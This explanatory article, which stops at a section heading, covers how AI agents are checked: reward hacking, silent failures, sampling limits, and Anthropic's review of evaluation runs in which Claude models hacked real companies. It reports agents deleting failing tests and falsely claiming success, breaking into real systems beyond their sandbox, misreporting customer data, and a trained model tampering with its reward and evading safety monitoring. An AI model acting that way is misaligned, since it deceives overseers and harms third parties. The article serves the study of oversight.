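# Checking AI agents that learn from experience: the limits of human review, anomaly detection and summaries

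## Agents that learn from experience and the records they leave

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Most agents today consist of a large language model and a surrounding program. The model writes the next action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and search databases. Each attempt at a task leaves a step-by-step record, which developers and outside auditors depend on to find out what the agent did. Agents now produce far more records than people can read, so most checking relies on scores, automated detectors and summaries written by other models. Each of these can leave out failures, including ones that some people would prefer not to find.

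### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A language-model agent attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a program, a second model or a person, scores the attempt. This score is the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the actions in highly scored attempts become more likely, and the process repeats with the altered model.

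The mathematics is short. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) writes one attempt as a sequence y = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that a tool returns. R(y) is the reward for the attempt. Training searches for the policy π, the rule by which the model picks its next action, that maximises

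J(π) = E[R(y)],

the average reward over the training tasks and over the attempts that the policy produces. In that paper R depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one. Everything before the final answer matters to the reward only through where it leads.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) describes, uses scores for whole attempts to change the probability of single actions. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards within the group. If eight attempts at a programming task yield two passes, worth 1 each, and six fails, worth 0, the average is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the average and each fail is 0.25 below it. Leaving aside a rescaling, the algorithm uses these differences as weights, raising the probability of the actions in the passing attempts and lowering the probability of those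 in the failing ones.

This calculation does not account for how an attempt passed. If one of the two passing attempts solved the problem and the other tricked the grader, training reinforces both equally. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) attributes it to rewards that only partly specify the objective, so that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward just as it would a real solution. Known methods include deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal of success.

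The records of past attempts can also be used in the next round of training. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a method that diagnoses what went wrong in an agent's failed attempts and generates practice tasks aimed at those weaknesses, so a failure that the diagnosis misses gets no practice task.

### Scalable methods and the "era of experience"

The best-known argument for this kind of learning is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, made early gains, and hit a plateau. Programs that relied on general methods and a great deal of computation then overtook theirs. Sutton names two methods that are scalable, search and learning, meaning that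 they keep improving as the available computation grows, even to very large amounts.

"Scalable" here describes how performance responds to computation, not whether anyone can understand what the method has found. Sutton recommends that researchers build in only the ability to discover things and let the machine make the discoveries. Designers who follow this advice cannot tell an agent's habits from its design, so they have to watch what it does.

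In 2025, David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and his former doctoral supervisor Sutton extended the argument to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and does not contain new theorems or technologies. They also argue that any fixed procedure for producing artificial data will fall behind as the agent grows stronger, whereas data from the agent's own interaction with its environment improves along with the agent. They expect such experience to "dwarf" human data in scale. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more.

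AlphaProof is a favourable case, though, because a formal proving system checks every proof mechanically. The checking therefore grew with the learning and needed little extra human attention. Silver and Sutton's essay also envisages health assistants, tutors and scientific agents that work for months or years, with rewards based on heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide measurements. None of these signals can establish that a piece of advice is correct, as a proof checker can for a proof. The Decoder's news summary of the essay, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, suggests that problems without a clear right or wrong answer may be the biggest obstacle. The essay is a forecast by two advocates of the approach, and its only figures for how far experience can outgrow human data come from AlphaProof.

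Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. But they also see three safety benefits in continual interaction. An agent that keeps learning can adapt to changes in its surroundings and modify behaviour that causes people concern or distress. Developers can correct a badly chosen reward step by step as signs of trouble appear. And where learning depends on physical experience, such as a drug trial, the time this takes may slow self-improvement. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

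The first two benefits seem real, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem and on the signal reaching the agent or its developers. A failure that nobody notices causes no concern, so it isn't corrected. The brake applies to laboratories and clinics, but does little to slow an agent that writes software.

### One run, step by step

The following record is invented.

1. A developer instructs an agent to repair the refund calculator of an online shop, because one of its 42 tests fails.
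2. The agent runs the tests. The output lists 41 passes and one failure: the calculator returned 100 where the test expected 90.
3. The agent changes a rounding rule in the calculator and runs the tests again, with the same result.
4. The agent deletes the file that holds the failing test.
5. The agent runs the tests a third time. The output lists 41 passes and no failures.
6. The agent's closing message reports that the calculator works and that all tests pass.

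The six steps make up one *run*, an agent's single attempt at a task from start to finish. The record of a run is its *transcript*, also commonly called a "log" or "trajectory". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) says that a transcript may include instructions, the model's messages and tool calls, tool results, timestamps, error codes and, in some set-ups, the model's written reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the invented run, the outcome is a calculator that still gives 100 instead of 90.

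The *grader* decides whether the run succeeded. If it is a program that runs whatever tests the project contains and awards 1 when none fails, the run earns 1 and training makes the deletion more likely. A grader with its own copy of all 42 tests, out of the agent's reach, would award 0. Training environments for software agents usually score the final code with hidden tests, according to *Coding or Cheating?*, but this blocks only some of the shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that retrieve the original fix instead of working one out. The final code then passes, and a reviewer needs the transcript to see where it came from.

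Coding agents sometimes delete tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". They built programming tasks in which a test contradicts the written specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. GPT-5, a leading model at the time but since overtaken, passed 54% of one set of these tasks and 76% of another, despite instructions not to modify the tests. Deletions were rare in a study of ordinary work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 fixes for slow software in which coding agents had changed test files. Three removed tests, and more than half only added new ones. The two findings are compatible because no agent could pass the *ImpossibleBench* tasks honestly.

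The invented run is a *silent failure*, one that raises no error message and stops nothing. The tests did report an error in step 2, but that report is gone by step 5. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, uses a slightly broader definition that includes any failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

The run is also a *false success*, in which the agent reports that the task is done when the state of the environment shows that it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, contrasts this with an honest failure, in which the agent acknowledges that it could not complete the task. If the closing message had reported that the calculator still returned 100, the run would have been an honest failure. How often failed runs end in a false claim varies greatly between settings. A silent failure need not involve a claim. If a nightly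 backup stops running and no message goes out, the failure is silent but is not a false success.

A *scanner* is an automated check that searches transcripts for a specific behaviour. It may follow a fixed rule, such as "flag every run in which the agent deletes a file with 'test' in its name", or ask a language model a question. The simplest scanner in Meridian Labs' documentation for its scanning software is a prompt with a yes-or-no question about the transcript.

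A scanner's *recall* is the share of real failures that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are real failures. Suppose that 1,000 transcripts include 20 in which an agent removed a test to get a pass, and that the file-deletion rule flags 25 transcripts, 15 of them correctly. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The ten false alarms might be runs in which a developer asked the agent to remove an outdated test. In the five failures that the rule missed, the agent might have emptied the test file instead of deleting it.

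Dubois and colleagues had the same problem with a real scanner. They searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused a task, but when they read the transcripts, they found refusals that used none of these words.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a reviewer can read the flagged transcripts. Measuring recall requires knowing which failures the scanner missed. This is possible with the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*, which an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Language models acting as monitors caught 86 to 89% of these shortcuts in short, self-contained problems and 42 to 65% in larger software projects.

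### Inconvenient failures

An *inconvenient failure* is one whose disclosure would disadvantage whoever reports it, whether a person, an organisation or a model. Disclosure may lower a benchmark score, delay a release or, for a model in training, reduce its reward. The deleted test is inconvenient for a manager who has promised the refund calculator by Friday, but welcome to an outside tester whose job is to find such failures. Because inconvenience depends on who reports the failure, it is distinct from rarity, silence and concealment.

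How rare a failure is and how inconvenient it is to report are separate questions. If one run in ten thousand wipes a customer's database, and it happens in the week before a launch, the failure is both rare and inconvenient. A crash that occurs only on 29 February is also rare, but reporting it would do little harm to anyone. A failure can also be inconvenient because it is common. If a vendor's agent deletes tests in a third of its runs, and its published score counts those runs as passes, admitting this would take away a large part of the score.

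A silent failure is one that gives no signal that something went wrong. Such failures are not always rare, or inconvenient for developers to report. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 records of agents at work, or about one in six. Most involved security requirements that unit tests do not cover. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with outside services that return faulty data to an agent without an error message. A developer who discovers such a fault has little to lose by reporting it, because the fault lies with the service.

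*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes the reverse case, a failure that was inconvenient but not silent. A "release owner" pressed Claude Opus 5.5 to help switch off a failing test that was holding up a release. The model refused to approve disabling the test but then approved removing only the failing check, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. Both parties knew about the failure, and a note in the code pointed to it, but the removed check could no longer flag failures.

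Deliberate concealment requires someone to know of a failure and keep it from others. A manager who reads step 4 of the invented transcript and drops the run from the report to save the release date conceals a failure because it is inconvenient. A security team that keeps a flaw quiet until a repair is ready also conceals it deliberately, but mainly to protect its users. Many other failures stay hidden without anyone concealing them. *FeatureArc* (2026) had coding agents build software in stages and found that in 94.9% of cases the agent never noticed an earlier failure in the stages that followed. Wu describes a personal assistant system in which a logging fault saved an error page to a cache that the language model used as source material. The model turned the page into a confidently worded analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered to the user as a routine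 digest. Failures in that system went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The evidence comes from a single installation, whose owner wrote the study with the help of an AI model, but it is enough to show that a system can produce a false report without anyone intending to deceive.

The invented run is harder to classify. Its transcript shows that the agent deleted the file and left the deletion out of its closing message, but it does not show whether anything in the model amounts to an intention to hide. Training in which deletions earned full reward could produce the same six steps.

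## How much people can read, and why checking must scale

### Reading time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, an English token is about three quarters of a word, so a transcript of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, one person would need 50 hours to read it once. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

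Both conversion rates are assumptions. The estimate could be too high, because transcripts are full of code, error output and web addresses, which contain fewer words per token than prose, and because reviewers can skip repeated file listings. But few people can check code at 250 words a minute, and to verify an agent's claim, a reviewer has to compare it with tool results from many steps earlier. Even if the true figure were a third of the estimate, one person would need about eleven years to review the 1,300 transcripts.

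Shortening transcripts helps little if there are more of them to read. In an assessment dated 9 September 2026, Anthropic described a search through about 481 million transcripts. Reading each one for a minute would take 8 million hours, or 40 years for a hundred full-time reviewers. Some runs are also very long. Those that led to this search each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one contained 1,881 actions.

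### What a random sample can find

The usual way to deal with more records than anyone can read is to read some of them at random. Suppose that a share p of all runs contains a certain failure, and that a reviewer reads n runs. Each run is free of the failure with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one failure is

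1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A reviewer who reads 30 transcripts has a 96% chance of seeing a failure if one run in ten fails, but only a 0.3% chance if one run in 10,000 fails.

The formula also shows how much a clean sample is worth. A reviewer who finds nothing in n runs can ask how high p could be before such a result became implausible, taking a probability of 5% as the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n runs contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A sample of 1,000 runs with no failures puts the rate below about 0.3%, but a developer with a million runs could draw such a sample even if close to 3,000 of them were failures.

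The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, because the failures they would notice are half as common as failures overall.

In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

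The formula needs a correction for larger samples because a reviewer does not read the same run twice. If the reviewer reads n of N runs, the probability of missing any given affected run is 1 − n/N, and the probability of missing all six is about (1 − n/N)⁶. This equals 0.05 when n/N ≈ 0.39, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run requires reading about 55,000 runs. At half an hour per 10,000-token transcript, that would take about 27,500 hours.

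Even that sample would probably have missed at least one of the three incidents. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, and the other two each attacked a different one. A sample of 55,000 runs has only about a 13% chance of including a run from each incident. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 137,000 runs, almost the entire set.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

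Anthropic began its review after OpenAI announced, on 21 July 2026, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw and had gone on to reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and a contractor of Redwood Research, examines the attack. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude, too, had been able to reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off.

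The review started on Thursday 23 July. That day Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the evaluation partner in whose environments the incidents had occurred. It published its account three days later.

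In all six runs the model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a fictional scenario in which it had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

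The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither company knew that the machines were online, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time or reading transcripts more thoroughly could have exposed the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, reports that the company had been monitoring its internal coding agents but had missed evaluations, especially those built by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. One run in 23,500 was affected, so a small random sample would most likely have contained none.

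Nobody outside Anthropic alerted it either. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done. A reader could also have mistaken the transcripts for normal ones, because a model in a capture-the-flag exercise is told to attack. Anyone who believed the prompt's statement about internet access would have assumed that the company under attack was fictional. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who welcomed the review but found the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning.

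The July review did miss an incident. According to the September assessment, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant records because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, scanned them, and found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January 2026, three months before what had seemed to be the earliest incident. The review failed because the search didn't select these transcripts, so better judgement about the ones it did select would not have helped.

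Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts, which included training runs, many evaluations unrelated to security, and the logs of subordinate agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July review, though the search would have missed any incident in a transcript the scan didn't flag.

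Finding the first three incidents took a day, but explaining them took more than six weeks. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September Anthropic had studied the models' written reasoning more closely, rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Studying seven runs, including the one from January, took a research team weeks.

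By then Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It was to last eight weeks at first, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early November 2026, so the number of incidents and the explanation of them still rest on Anthropic's own account. Two other METR publications from that autumn concern Anthropic but cover different matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section from the report alone. A METR report of 5 November examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

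### The argument for checking that scales

The argument has three premises: experience grows with computation, human attention doesn't, and training reinforces whatever the grader wrongly accepts. If all three hold, unchecked errors can multiply, and the amount of checking has to grow with the amount of learning.

#### Experience grows with computation

Sutton's essay on scalable methods and the sequel he wrote with Silver make the general case for this premise, and Anthropic's experience fits it. The company ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 on a set of 40 challenges. Its review 17 months later covered 141,006 runs. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a model can attempt one challenge many times, but the amount to check clearly grew. Training grew too, and by the spring of 2026, Anthropic says, it was producing training environments faster than its systems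 could vet them.

When a failure is common and its cases share a cause, reviewers don't need to read more transcripts as the number of runs grows. If the failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, a random sample of n runs has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one case, regardless of the total. For example, if agents delete tests in 5% of runs, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing a case, whether there are ten thousand runs or ten million. The developer can then repair the grader without tracking down every deletion. For failures like this, reading a few dozen transcripts is probably the best use of a reviewer's time.

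Sampling does not work for rare, severe failures, where the number of cases matters as well as the rate. At a rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a hundred thousand runs contain about four break-ins and ten million contain about 425. A sample may give a fair estimate of the rate, but the developer still has to find out which organisations to notify.

#### Human attention does not

Organisations can redirect their staff's attention, up to a point. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to reward hacking. In a separate effort to harden its security, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Both measures interrupted other work. A company can rent ten times as many processors far more easily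 than it can find ten times as many people who understand its training environments.

Reviewers can also catch more by choosing where to look, and the July review is strong evidence for this. Once someone had asked the right question, it took one day to find three incidents that sampling would almost certainly have missed. Rare failures are often easy to find when they leave a distinctive trace, such as a public web address in the transcript of a machine that should be offline. Choosing where to look can also help when reviewers only read a sample. If a tenth of the 141,006 runs had come from Irregular's environments (the true share may be different), a random sample of 1,000 from that tenth would have had about a 36% chance of including an affected run, instead of 4%.

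But OpenAI's misfortune prompted the question. The same transcripts had been available since April, and nobody had thought to search them for this kind of failure. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. People can often judge a concrete piece of behaviour more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, and some requirements seem so obvious that nobody writes them down until a program violates them. A targeted search therefore works best for kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

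Targeting can also leave a great deal to read. Anthropic's initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would have needed 153,000 hours, or 77 working years, to read them. Nearly all flags are false alarms when real failures are this rare. Anthropic had to use a model for the second stage too. The search let its designers cover far more transcripts than they could have read themselves, but only because machines did almost all of the reading.

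#### Training reinforces whatever the grader wrongly accepts

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a task has no honest solution, an agent tricks the grader in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds that an attempt is rewarded. The odds of a trick start at 1 to 99. After seven rounds they are 128 to 99, so the agent cheats in 56% of attempts, and after ten rounds it cheats in 91%.

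Honest solutions, where they exist, slow the spread of tricks because they also earn reward. If the agent starts with 20% honest solutions, 5% tricks and 75% failures, both kinds of success grow at a constant ratio of four to one. The agent ends up near 80% honest solutions and 20% tricks. Its score approaches 100%, and the share of tricks has quadrupled even though the algorithm rewarded both equally. Real training is less regular, and an agent won't learn a trick it never tries.

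To test the effect on a real model, Anthropic trained a large one on 80 of its own training environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had judged exploitable. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. It tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

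The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can spread well beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. It does not show how much cheating a model learns in an ordinary training run, because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws. Elsewhere in the September assessment, however, a language-model classifier flagged training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Such episodes made up roughly 2 to 4% of training for five models, and the share did not grow as training went on. A wrongly accepted action can become more common, but it does not have to, particularly if developers repair the environments or reward restraint elsewhere.

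Exact automatic checks would seem to remove the problem, because if the grader never accepts a wrong answer, training has no wrong answers to reinforce. AlphaProof learned from such checks, and for formal mathematics this argument is nearly decisive.

Software is harder, for reasons that Krentsel and colleagues set out. They describe an evaluator E that accepts a program P if it meets the written requirements R in a model M of the environment where the program will run:

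E(P, R, M) = pass.

A sound formal proof can establish that P satisfies R in every situation that M allows, but not that R captures what people want or that M resembles the real world. In the paper's main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's new program achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated each one when asked for it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to require the store to keep what users put into it.

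A proof would not have helped here, because the program satisfied the requirements as written. The paper argues from cases, so it doesn't estimate how often such gaps matter. It does show that "exact" checking establishes only that a program matches its specification. When the specification is complete, as it nearly is for a theorem, checking can grow with computation and take little human effort. Otherwise, someone still has to notice what the specification left out.

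#### Unchecked errors can multiply

Whether they do depends on how often agents fail, and better models may fail less. A recent Anthropic test supports this. The researchers deliberately left security flaws in closed test environments. Outside these environments, they placed login details or files that would help a model finish its task. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and four newer models in 0.6 to 1.6%.

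That is a large improvement, although some of it may reflect the test. In 43 to 67% of scenarios, the four newer models raised the possibility that they were being tested, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers do not know whether suspicion or training explains the newer models' caution. Newer models were also not always safer. In a simulated capture-the-flag task from the September assessment, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, the later Mythos 5 in 82%, and Opus 5, later still, in 31%. The test actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

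Even steady progress would not settle the matter, because the number of failures that escape notice depends on three quantities:

undetected failures = N × p × (1 − r),

where N is the number of runs, p is the failure rate and r is the recall of the checks. A fall in p from 25.8% to 1.6% is a sixteenfold improvement, and a sixteenfold increase in runs cancels it. If runs grow faster than failure rates fall, only better recall can keep the number of undetected failures from rising. With ten times as many runs and an unchanged failure rate, a check that used to find 90% of failures would have to find 99%.

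Reviewers also learn less from reading a fixed number of transcripts as models improve and fail less often. At a failure rate of 25.8%, a reviewer who reads eleven transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For the same chance, the reviewer would have to read about 500 transcripts at a rate of 0.6%, and tens of thousands at the rate of the July incidents.

Existing methods may be enough where failures are common or proofs cover everything that matters. For rare but serious failures in open-ended work, an automatic check has to cover every run and leave a small share for people to review. The real-time monitor that Anthropic introduced after the incidents works this way. It scans for attempts to escape a test environment, and when it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

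However, adding reviewing agents cannot remove the risk of a wrong acceptance if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. Ten reviewers who had only the benchmark's predictable values to check against could all have approved the database that stored nothing. One wrong acceptance can spread quickly because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, software reaches its users automatically and at scale.

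## What scores and agents' own reports leave out

To find out how an agent did, most people look first at its score or its closing message, not the transcript. The score reduces the run to a pass or a fail, and the message reduces it to a few sentences. Both are easy to collect for every run, but they leave out most of what happened. Scores can also be wrong, and correcting them can reverse the ranking of two models.

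### Scores that are too high or too low

A score is too high when an agent passes without the ability the test is meant to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from evaluation organisations. Some agents had looked up the answers. On a cybersecurity benchmark, agents found the secret strings in solutions posted online, and web-browsing agents copied answers from their benchmark's own dataset. Others took shortcuts, such as "reproducing" a figure from a scientific paper by reading a text file instead of running the analysis. A few altered the grading code so that it reported success whatever they did.

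A score is too low when an agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. Tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations. The research organisation Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Refusals have the same effect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models in a cybersecurity test sometimes declined the task and sometimes stopped engaging with it, and both counted as failures. Anyone who saw only the score could have concluded that the models couldn't carry out the attacks, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety test.

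Tasks can also be impossible to pass honestly. In Sierra's benchmark tau-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and a second model plays the customer. The grader compares the agent's actions and the resulting database with an answer key. Kirgis and colleagues looked for airline tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

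The effect on the scores was large. Kirgis and colleagues measured pass^5, the probability that an agent passes a task on all five of five attempts. If an agent passed c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. The measure is strict: an agent that passes 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^5 of only 33%. The average over 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Together these figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which therefore contributed almost nothing but failures.

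The procedure examined only failed runs, so the correction could not account for tasks that agents passed when they should have failed. Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An earlier review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were among the 25.

Even an accurate score leaves out a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores on the sound tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a METR study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions.

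Kirgis and colleagues accept in theory that better benchmarks could solve these problems without anyone reading transcripts, but they expect agents to keep finding shortcuts that no designer foresaw. Their case study only partly supports this expectation, since a careful check of the answer keys against the policy could have caught some of the faults before any agent ran. Measurement problems are not limited to tau-bench. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws on 27 papers about the limitations of agents and makes such problems one of its six categories.

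### Passes that broke the rules

An agent can reach the right result by a route that its operator would never allow. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens on tau-bench. Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted the airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 also served as the judge, with access to the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. A pass counted only if it cleared six gates:

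- *Policy compliance:* the agent's actions obeyed the rules.
- *Policy faithfulness:* the agent described the rules correctly.
- *Execution consistency:* the agent's claims about its actions matched what it had done.
- *Data faithfulness:* the agent reported data as its tools had returned them.
- *Intent adherence:* the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- *Question fulfilment:* the agent answered the customer's questions or explained why it could not.

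Each gate yields 1 or 0, and so does the benchmark's own verdict U. The gated score is the product

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆,

so a single violation turns a pass into a fail. Cao and colleagues call a pass that fails a gate a "corrupt success".

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, gated | Airline, original | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
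| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The share of corrupt successes ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks. The gates cut Mistral-Large-3's airline success rate from 40% to 9%. They also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points on the original score but trailed it by eleven once the gates were applied. Reliability fell the most. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but on only 24% without a violation.

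In one of the airline runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. The run passed because the grader checked only that the agent had looked up the account and had not changed the database. The colleague would have had good reason to trust the note and pay the compensation.

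Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes, and confirmed 94 to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that the violations were real, at least for the airline. Their check does not show how many corrupt successes the judge missed, so the true share could be higher. The gates also do not distinguish a misquoted fee from an unauthorised refund, so the figures measure how often agents departed from procedure in any way, not how often they would have harmed a customer.

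The benchmark caused some of the violations. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered to book a new flight instead, which the policy permits. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The judge marked the agent down for promising a booking and not making it. The grader passed the run because the database was unchanged. It would have failed the run if the agent had made the booking, even though the task's written criteria only forbade cancelling or changing the old reservation.

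The faulty answer keys that Kirgis and colleagues found may also have added to the count of corrupt successes, if they were still in the version that Cao and colleagues used. When a key requires an action the policy forbids, an agent has to break the policy to pass. But the faulty keys could not explain the retail results, where the share of corrupt successes was about as high as for the airline, or higher.

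### Claims of success that the database contradicts

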